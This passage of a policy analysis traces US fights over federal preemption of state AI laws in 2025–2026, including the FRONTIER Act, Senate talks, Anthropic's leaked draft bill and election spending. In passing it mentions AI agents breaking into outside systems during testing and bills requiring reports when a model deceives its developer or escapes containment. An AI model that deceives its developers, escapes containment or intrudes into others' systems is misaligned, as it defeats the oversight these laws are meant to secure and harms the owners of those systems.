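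They also gave up little with this vote. The amendment left the rest of Trump's bill intact, and the bill passed a few hours later by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that had first adopted the ban, said within days that he would look for another way to override state laws.

### The defence bill and the executive order

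The next attempt came in November, when Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence spending bill. Trump, who had been publicly silent in July, now demanded it. UnHerd (2025) reported that he also threatened to sue states that passed their own AI laws and to cut their federal funding. Bannon and Hawley again opposed preemption, as did the Democratic governor of California and the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas. Demand Progress's letter from more than 250 organisations was part of this campaign.

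Congress dropped the provision in early December. In *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, ARI credited state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The alliance had plainly held together after its summer victory, but its opponents had kept up the threat of a ban, so its members had no chance to drift apart. This provision was also easier to defeat in one respect. Republicans had passed the budget package alone, but they could not do that with a defence bill, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

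Trump held back a draft executive order while Republicans in Congress looked for a bill to attach the ban to, then signed an order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. The threats resembled Cruz's funding condition, but this time the alliance had no vote in Congress to win.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and five other Democrats later introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, and five House Democrats introduced a matching bill. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* lists no Republican sponsors. Republicans could much more easily oppose a clause Trump had said nothing about than support repealing an order he had signed. But the bill is a poor test of who would have supported repeal, because it came from the minority party and had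 little chance of passing.

### What the allies never had to settle

Nearly all the opponents agreed that Congress should not stop states from acting while it had no AI rules of its own. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media complained that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it misguided, especially while nobody had proposed comprehensive federal rules. Blackburn said states had to remain free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy law.

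This argument loses its force once Congress does offer something. Blackburn had already stated her terms. Paxton told AP that she wanted a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to deal with matters that affected their residents. Under her plan, Congress might handle bioweapons while Texas handled chatbots, which could suit a safety group as long as the federal rules were strong. It would suit a union less, because employers could argue that software used to manage workers across the country was a matter of interstate commerce. After the July vote, a coalition that included Common Sense Media and Encode told congressional leaders that it would welcome federal rules as long as states kept their authority, which left little room to trade one for the other.

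The allies also disagreed about what AI might do, but they could all want the ban removed without agreeing on any law to replace it. Joe Allen, who works on *War Room*, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Roger McNamee, an investor and industry critic quoted in the same article, thinks AI systems only apply statistics to old data and could endanger humanity only by causing mass unemployment and then revolution.

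Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute all publicly opposed the Blackburn–Cruz compromise in June, and ARI also opposed the defence-bill provision. In June, at least, they had no safety rules to gain by breaking with their allies. The compromise would have weakened state authority and added nothing on frontier models, and in the two-issue model both groups reject such an offer. Whistleblower advocates faced something closer to a real trade-off in December, when they refused to accept preemption in return for federal whistleblower protections. Safety groups faced a similar choice in 2026, after members of Congress put frontier safety rules and preemption in the same bill.

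## The federal bills that offered safety rules in exchange for preemption, 2026

In 2025, Congress offered safety groups nothing in return for the state laws it wanted to block. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and two more members of each party released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have put binding federal duties on the largest AI developers in exchange for stopping states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years.

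Sponsors publish a discussion draft to collect objections before they introduce a bill, so even a group that liked most of this text had good reason to complain loudly about the rest.

### What the June draft offered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) followed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois in most of its safety rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had a year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and would then have had to follow it. Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Federal or state attorneys general could have sued for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

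In some respects the draft went further than the state laws. It would have required developers to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, a duty that California's legislature had removed from SB 53. But *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them.

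The draft also required more of auditors than Illinois does. The Commerce Department would have licensed "independent verification organisations" to check every six months that companies followed their own frameworks, and to judge whether the frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The standard was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is loose, because a company can always predict large benefits, but an outsider would at least have had to consider whether the model was too dangerous.

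In exchange, no state could have enforced a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training a model and deciding, before release, whether it was safe enough. States would have kept their general laws, their common law and their rules on how people use AI after its release. The Future of Privacy Forum judged this far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. But it warned that many state laws do not separate development from use, so courts would have had to decide which ones states could still enforce.

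The frontier duties, the audits and the preemption clause would all have expired three years after enactment. Preemption would have started at once, but developers would have had a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. States would therefore have given up three years of authority for about two years of federal frameworks and audits. For up to a year, California could not have enforced its own framework requirement and no federal one would have applied.

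The draft also included protections for workers. Employers would have had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor", and employees who reported violations of federal AI law could have won reinstatement and double back pay if their employer punished them. These provisions could have given unions a reason to support the draft, since they had little reason to value the frontier rules themselves.

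### Reactions in June

Trahan almost immediately had to defend the draft against complaints from some Democrats and advocacy groups that it would fail to rein in AI companies. She responded on Boston public radio on 5 June, according to WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026). The reactions below come from Roll Call, Trahan's office and Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

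| Group | What it did | What it liked | What it objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Ran adverts in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws | Nothing in its first statement | Preemption, a "generational mistake" |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Issued a mixed statement | Support from both parties; the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control | Preemption, which the safety rules did not justify |
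| Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups | Asked congressional leaders to reject the draft | Nothing | The loss of the only protections people have |
| Public Knowledge | Opposed the draft but offered to work on it | The chance to negotiate | A clause that would block even light state rules on transparency |
| NetChoice, a technology trade group | Supported the effort in general | Education and workforce provisions | An "aggressive auditing regime" |

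ARI started its advertising campaign a few days before the sponsors published the text, so it was campaigning against preemption in general, as it had in 2025, rather than against the exchange in the draft. Campaigning that early was a sensible way to put pressure on Trahan while she could still change the text, but it made ARI look unwilling to bargain.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI left more room for a deal. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, a test that a better bill could pass. He thought this draft fell well short because states had done far more to protect children and consumers.

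The signers of the Demand Progress letter included the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. The SEIU signed despite the layoff notices and whistleblower protections. Either these provisions were too small to make up for the loss of state authority, or the union would not trade that authority at all. The two-issue model allows for the first explanation and the advocacy coalition framework for the second, but the union's signature alone is not enough to tell which is right.

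The main safety groups did not sign that letter. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI objected separately, so the groups that had campaigned together in 2025 were now mostly working on their own.

### What changed in seven weeks

Obernolte introduced the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan and four other original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill kept only the parts of the June draft that dealt with the Commerce Department's work on frontier models. The table compares the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

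| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in a year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Outside check on compliance | Every six months, by a licensed body | Yearly, by an independent auditor |
| Outside check on whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months, by a licensed body | At least every six months, by a licensed body, for the very largest developers |
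| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | Court orders to comply with the rules | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier risks |
| Expiry of the federal rules | Three years | None |
| Expiry of preemption | Three years | None |
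| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Notice of layoffs caused by AI | Yes | No |

The new spending threshold would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which New York's revenue threshold had left out. The definition of a critical safety incident now included cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

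The emergency orders were the biggest addition for safety groups. If a licensed body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to about 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. After that, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it based on new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

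No state has a comparable power, because New York's governor removed the release ban from the RAISE Act. The federal power would have helped only if someone recognised the danger in time and the Secretary was willing to act. The Secretary serves a president who dismissed safety warnings as a hoax that September. The bill would also have barred all federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a future administration wanted to move faster.

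Preemption became narrower but permanent. States could no longer impose requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. They could still regulate the use of AI, their own purchases of AI and, under an explicit exemption, harm to children. ARI feared that loose drafting might still displace laws protecting patients and consumers. The incident-reporting clause partly supports this concern, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not limited to catastrophic ones. A state that required developers to report medical errors might have to argue in court that it was regulating the use of AI.

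Narrowing the clause also changed which groups stood to lose from the deal. The June draft threatened laws on training data and watermarks, and possibly laws on chatbots, so writers, consumers and parents all stood to lose protections. The FRONTIER Act mostly threatened SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which safety groups had spent two years winning. Safety groups would therefore receive most of the benefit but also take most of the losses, while privacy and children's safety groups would give up fairly little.

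### Who moved, and how far

This helps explain why Public Knowledge, a consumer group, moved further than ARI did. It had objected that the June clause was too broad, and the July clause covered only the subjects on which the bill set federal rules. Nicholas Garcia, the group's senior policy counsel, wrote that frontier AI "needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails" and called the bill the best proposal so far. The two-issue model predicts that safety groups will accept such a trade before groups that care more about state authority. In this case, Public Knowledge moved toward the bill sooner than ARI, one of the safety movement's closest allies, because the revision had removed most of what Public Knowledge stood to lose.

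ARI still complained that preemption would start years before the federal audits, and under the bill's text, the audits might never become mandatory. Developers would have a year to hire a licensed auditing body, starting when the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If the Commerce Department never licensed one, that year would never start, but the states would still have lost their authority.

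The gap was smaller for ordinary compliance audits. Any qualified independent auditor could perform them, and large developers would need them within a year of enactment. If Congress had passed the bill in 2026, these audits could have started before the Illinois audits due in 2028. ARI's complaint is therefore strongest about the deeper assessments of whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which no state requires.

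ARI also objected that the FRONTIER Act's preemption never expired. In the June draft, the federal duties would have lapsed along with the preemption, while the FRONTIER Act made both permanent. A group might prefer permanence if it expected Congress to strengthen the rules over time, but if it expected Congress to neglect them, it would want states to regain their authority automatically. ARI also pointed out that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, which was clearly worse than the June draft.

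Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, but said important issues remained and promised to keep working with the sponsors. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called it the strongest federal proposal to date. AVERI had reason to favor the bill, which would greatly expand its own field of AI auditing.

In comments that Lori Trahan's office collected, Charlie Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also thought it had flaws and that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". His praise is harder to discount because he co-wrote the 2025 legal analysis that helped defeat the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, and he would presumably have noticed similar problems in this bill.

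He was comparing written bills, and how much this one would reduce risk depends on the auditors. Developers would choose and pay them. The bill would make licensed auditors immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, so their main risk would be losing their licence. They could lose it if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, which gives them a reason to be strict, though the developers paying them would want them to be lenient. The government would have to supervise the auditors closely, and the Commerce Department would first have to hire staff to do it.

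### The Senate talks

Separate negotiations in the Senate moved quickly in early September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing that summer. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By the next day the senators were disagreeing about how far it should go, but Gold (2026) still considered the bill the most likely way for Congress to act that year, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

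The Senate negotiators were considering a different kind of law from the FRONTIER Act. Two Senate aides described a proposal that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This "duty of care" resembled the one in SB 1047, which none of the later state laws had restored. Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

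For a safety group, the rules in this offer were probably the best yet. But like every earlier offer, it preempted state law, which was a defect for anyone defending state authority.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan call for House action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But that same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut".

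### The letter of 16 September

The letter that twenty organisations sent to the Senate's leaders was also dated 16 September. As published by ARI (2026), it set three minimum conditions for any federal law on frontier AI: the government must set binding safety standards, independent evaluators must examine advanced models, and states must keep the right to go beyond the federal rules.

Encode and Public Knowledge both signed the letter, less than two months after praising the FRONTIER Act, which failed the letter's last condition. The bill met the condition on independent evaluation, at least for the largest developers. It partly met the condition on standards, since the Commerce Department would have written minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but companies would still have made the first decision to release a model. It failed the last condition because it set a ceiling on state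 rules about transparency, audits and incidents, when the letter demanded a federal floor.

Their positions are more consistent than they look. Calvin had praised the direction of the FRONTIER Act but had not endorsed it as a finished bill. Public Knowledge had gone further, but it could consider the bill the best so far and still ask for more while senators were writing another. The summer's incidents may also have convinced both groups that they could ask for more.

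One sentence in the letter was easier for everyone to accept: "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." A supporter of the FRONTIER Act could read that as allowing an exchange for stronger ones. The sentence before it is less flexible, because there the signers ask Congress to preserve the states' right to add further rules. A signer who later accepted a federal ceiling on state rules would have to explain that to nineteen allies.

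The letter also put the main safety groups back on the same side as Demand Progress Action, whose sister organisation had run the June campaign. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and ARI all signed, but AVERI did not. Common Sense Media also signed, even though the FRONTIER Act explicitly protected state laws on children's safety, its main issue. That exemption evidently had not persuaded it to drop the general demand for state authority.

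The individual signers included Alex Bores. SB 53's effect on his RAISE Act had given him a particular reason to want a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### The stall and the White House accord

By 28 September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The next morning Everett and Gold reported that the bipartisan safety talks had stalled.

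The twenty organisations probably did not cause this. Senators already disagreed about the bill's scope before the letter appeared, and little time remained before the election. Republican senators had also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other safety bills. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally requires every senator's consent, so those failures are weak evidence of how a majority would have voted.

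President Trump and leading AI executives signed their voluntary accord on 29 September. The letter had already dismissed voluntary commitments as reaching "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord may have reduced the pressure on Congress, because members could cite it as action already taken. But a voluntary agreement cannot override state law, so companies that wanted a single national standard still needed Congress, which left advocates with something to bargain over.

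Democrats also made their own proposals. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, published a framework on catastrophic AI risk. The same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Republicans controlled both chambers, so neither proposal could pass without Republican votes. Advocates could learn more from the proposals about the Democrats' opening position than about what deal was possible.

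### Whether to accept a trade or wait

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the FRONTIER Act "a good bill" and "actually worth going for". He has also criticised the strategy against preemption, arguing that the 2025 alliance bound safety groups to reject a good trade. The safety groups reply that the terms would improve if they held out.

Leicht's charge is stronger for 2026 than for 2025. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise contained no frontier AI rules, so safety groups gave up nothing by opposing it. In 2026 they were offered safety rules in exchange for preemption, but their earlier partners included unions and rights groups that rejected any federal ceiling on state rules. A safety group that accepted a ceiling might have had to fight the next moratorium without those partners, a drawback of the alliance even if none of them ever threatened to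 leave.

The groups' behaviour suggests the bond was fairly loose. The main safety groups stayed off the June letter, and Encode publicly praised the revised bill. Public Knowledge backed it and was still accepted as a signatory of the September letter. But none of the main safety groups that signed in September had given the FRONTIER Act an unconditional endorsement, and by signing they made it harder for themselves to accept a ceiling later. They may have acted out of loyalty, or they may have agreed with ARI about the bill's faults and would have criticised it even without allies.

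Some evidence supports the reply that terms would improve, since each refusal came before a better offer. In mid-2025 Congress was considering a five- or ten-year ban on state laws, with no safety rules in return. By June 2026 the offer was a three-year ban on one kind of state law, in exchange for audits. The July version narrowed the preemption and would have let the government suspend a dangerous model. In September senators discussed adding a duty of care.

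The refusals were not the only cause. Models had become more dangerous in the meantime, and the summer's incidents had frightened legislators. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy thought the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had been "watching the same news as the rest of us". They also credited detailed criticism from Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft while offering to help fix it. The terms might therefore have improved just as much if every safety group had supported the June draft and listed the changes it wanted.

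The two-issue model, in which the trade was worth 2 to a safety group and a federal floor was worth 3, left out the cost of waiting. Call this cost *d*. It includes the harm done in the meantime by models that nobody has audited, and the group pays it whether or not the better deal comes. If *p* is the chance that refusing leads to the better deal, refusing is worth 3*p* − *d* on average, so it is the better choice only if

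*p* > (2 + *d*) / 3

If the loss from waiting is 0.4, the group needs a better than 80% chance of getting the improved deal to justify refusing the current one. If the loss is 1 or more, it should never refuse, however likely the improved deal is.

The answer depends on two assumptions that people in this argument rarely state: what happens if no better deal arrives, and whether the present deal would become law even with the group's support. The table keeps the loss from waiting at 0.4 and changes one assumption at a time.

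| Assumption | Chance of a better deal that would justify refusing |
|---|---|
| The present deal would pass, and refusing otherwise leads to nothing | Above 80% |
| Refusing otherwise leaves states free to pass more laws like Illinois', worth 1 | Above 70% |
| Refusing otherwise leads to a ban on state laws with no safety rules, worth −1 | Above 85% |
| The present deal has only an even chance of passing, so accepting it is worth 1 | Above about 47% |

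Leicht is more convincing on the first assumption. Congress passes so little AI legislation that few people could honestly have put the chance of a stronger federal law above 80%. But the last row may be closer to the facts, since even Bullock, who admired the bill, doubted that it would pass. A group gives up much less by refusing a deal that would probably have failed anyway. Leicht would need to show that support from safety groups would have made the bill considerably more likely to pass. Given the objections of Republican senators and the president, that support might not have been enough.

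The timing of a refusal also matters. Objecting to the June draft did little harm, because the sponsors had asked for objections and produced a better text in seven weeks. If the loss from that delay was 0.05, the chance needed to justify objecting was only about 68%. Refusing a finished bill just before an election would have done more harm, because the next opportunity might have been a year away and frontier models change a great deal in that time.

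Groups could also take a position between accepting and refusing. AVERI supported the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal system was ready. If the sponsors had agreed, this would have removed ARI's most practical objection without restoring full state authority. This demand is less likely to prevent a bill from passing than a demand for a complete federal floor, but it gives less to allies who want states to be permanently free to pass stricter rules.

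The analysis so far values the deal only for a safety group. In the two-issue model, a labour or child-safety group loses 1.4 from the same trade, so it should refuse almost regardless of how likely a better outcome is. Its advice to wait may be sincere, but it would give the same advice even if waiting were a bad bet for people worried about catastrophe.

### The November revision

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full bill text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. How the new text treats state laws matters most for the argument about waiting. If it preserves the stronger ones, Trahan will have conceded what the September signers asked for, and they can fairly argue that holding out improved the proposed terms. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of their letter from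 that of the election and the summer's incidents.

Winning a better text would not vindicate the groups' whole strategy, because the revised bill could lose its Republican support. Under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. A floor therefore gives them much less than a ceiling does, and it removes the main reason for industry and many Republicans to support the bill. This makes Obernolte's position more important than Trahan's. In the calculation, the value of 3 applies only to a better bill that becomes law, and a revised bill that loses its Republican support is worth no more than the one the groups turned down.

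Nothing since July has proved Leicht right either. The House did not vote on the FRONTIER Act before the election, so no one can show that safety groups gave up a law they could have had. The delay has set them back somewhat, since no federal rule yet requires an outside audit of a frontier model, but it has also set back the groups that praised the bill. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, where advocates would face the same choice but negotiate with different members.

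## AI companies and campaign money inside the safety coalition

Anthropic helps fund the campaign for AI rules that would bind it. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Public First Action works alongside super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network. Carson also runs ARI, so the gift connected Anthropic to one of the main groups bargaining over federal rules for companies like Anthropic.

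Anthropic had a record of supporting such rules. It asked California to narrow SB 1047 in 2024, then endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and backed the Illinois audit law in 2026. In a reply to critics reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. His account fits Anthropic's request at the time that developers disclose more detail about their tests and safeguards.

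But SB 53 required little that Anthropic was not already doing, since the company had published a safety policy before any state required one. A company in that position gains from a law that makes careless rivals do the same. Its support can be sincere as well as useful, but it is likely to end when a rule would let someone else stop the company's own models.

### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), its terms were close to the FRONTIER Act's on preemption but weaker on enforcement.

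| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a developer's safeguards | Bodies licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, cyberattack or loss of control |
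| State laws displaced | Transparency, audits and incident reporting | The same, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Who can tighten the standards later | Commerce or Congress | Only Congress |

Fear of a hostile administration is a reasonable argument for giving the decision to a court. The executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, as Hashim notes, and a commerce secretary who can suspend models could use that power against a company the president dislikes. But that fear doesn't explain two other parts of the draft. The court would have had to consider the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the text did not ask it to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the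 cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Bullock, Calvin and AVERI had all spoken well of the FRONTIER Act in July. AVERI's Nat Purser now said that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Their tone could change without their values changing because, in the two-issue model, Anthropic's draft took away at least as much state authority as the FRONTIER Act and provided less safety. The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in places, with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

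Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and left out some things it would like to see in law. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it would settle for. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's allies because a legislator who wants a weak bill can cite the AI company best known for its concern about safety, much as New York's governor used SB 53 to scale back the RAISE Act.

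### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin also listed nine recent actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's safety claims. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. That version dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic made the change in February, the same month it donated to Public First Action.

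In a long reply, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better but defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He countered Calvin's list with decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He calls the strategy behind them a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the frontier to show that AI can be built responsibly and so raise standards across the industry.

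Comparing the two lists cannot settle the argument, because an expensive precaution may still be too small for the danger. Anthropic can also use the strategy to justify almost anything that keeps it at the frontier as a safety measure. A commitment to stop under stated conditions would have limited that reasoning, but Anthropic gave up that kind of commitment in February. It can fairly say that stopping alone might only give the lead to someone less careful. But without such a commitment, its allies cannot know in advance when the company would put safety first.

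### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, appealed to the companies' employees in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), published on 8 October. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that he had once avoided facing the dangers because he loved his research, and that he was not judging those who stayed. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

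Bengio rejected two common reasons for staying in the race: that China would otherwise get to self-improving AI first, and that only one's own company would deploy it morally. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to. A week earlier he had briefed the UN Security Council, where Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave speeches he found very similar to his own. He took this as a sign that their warnings had done little to change what their companies did.

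These employees could go to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio is therefore an interested party, but LawZero also answers the objection that safety researchers have nowhere else to work. Some had already left for other reasons. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

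Bengio admitted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Employees can also sometimes influence their companies' politics. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network, after pressure from technology workers. If everyone who might apply such pressure took Bengio's advice, the companies would face less of it from inside. A few prominent departures, however, attract attention without emptying the safety teams.

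### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and public support, has weakened its safety pledges and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

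The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but justifies singling Anthropic out on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The complaint is therefore that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its reputation, and a reader could accept all of it and still think Anthropic is safer than its competitors.

The signers disagree about much else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute signed, as did three leaders of PauseAI and its national and international branches. Other signers were Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, also signed, as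 did Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism who has spent years attacking other signers' account of AI risk. Some signers also had commercial reasons, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs his own AI company.

People with such different views could sign because nobody had to agree on a remedy. Verdon thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation and PauseAI's leaders think it wants too little, but both could call the company "self-serving". The signers resembled a blocking coalition, except that they had no bill to block. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, presented their disagreement as a strength, saying that they all recognised the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

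The absences from the website are also informative, but they need careful interpretation because it displays only about 90 names, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. The displayed names do not include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton or Stuart Russell, or anyone identified with Encode, ARI, Public First, Public Knowledge, Common Sense Media or a large union federation. Of the main safety groups that had signed the September letter to the Senate, only the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are represented among the displayed names.

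Anthropic's money may not explain ARI's absence, since Calvin, who had criticized Anthropic as harshly as anyone, is missing too. A group that negotiates over bills may want to remain able to work with Anthropic, regardless of who funds the group. Bengio had asked people to leave all frontier companies, so he might also have disliked singling one out.

According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center was directly involved in one case, since its Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, which lost several enforcement powers after Anthropic objected. The October draft is a second example. SB 53 and the Illinois law are counterexamples, so the accusation is true of some bills but misleading about the company's whole record.

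Amodei's reply to Calvin three weeks earlier remains Anthropic's fullest answer to these charges. He welcomed harsh criticism of companies as large as his and stood by Anthropic's record. The statement does not seem to have deterred investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

### The election money

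Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It says it supports federal regulation, and it has opposed state legislators who wrote AI laws. Leading the Future and Public First both have a separate super PAC for each party, so that each PAC can use its own party's staff and arguments. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and Public First has Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

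Smaller groups joined them during 2026. Curi reported on the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that organises technology workers. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) and *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) cover Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers Public First Action's campaign among conservatives.

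| Group | Wants | Reported sums | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Federal rules | Over $140 million raised | Candidates of both parties |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $15 million for one project | Support for safeguards among Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules | $1.2 million | Opposing two Republicans and a Democrat backed by Leading the Future |
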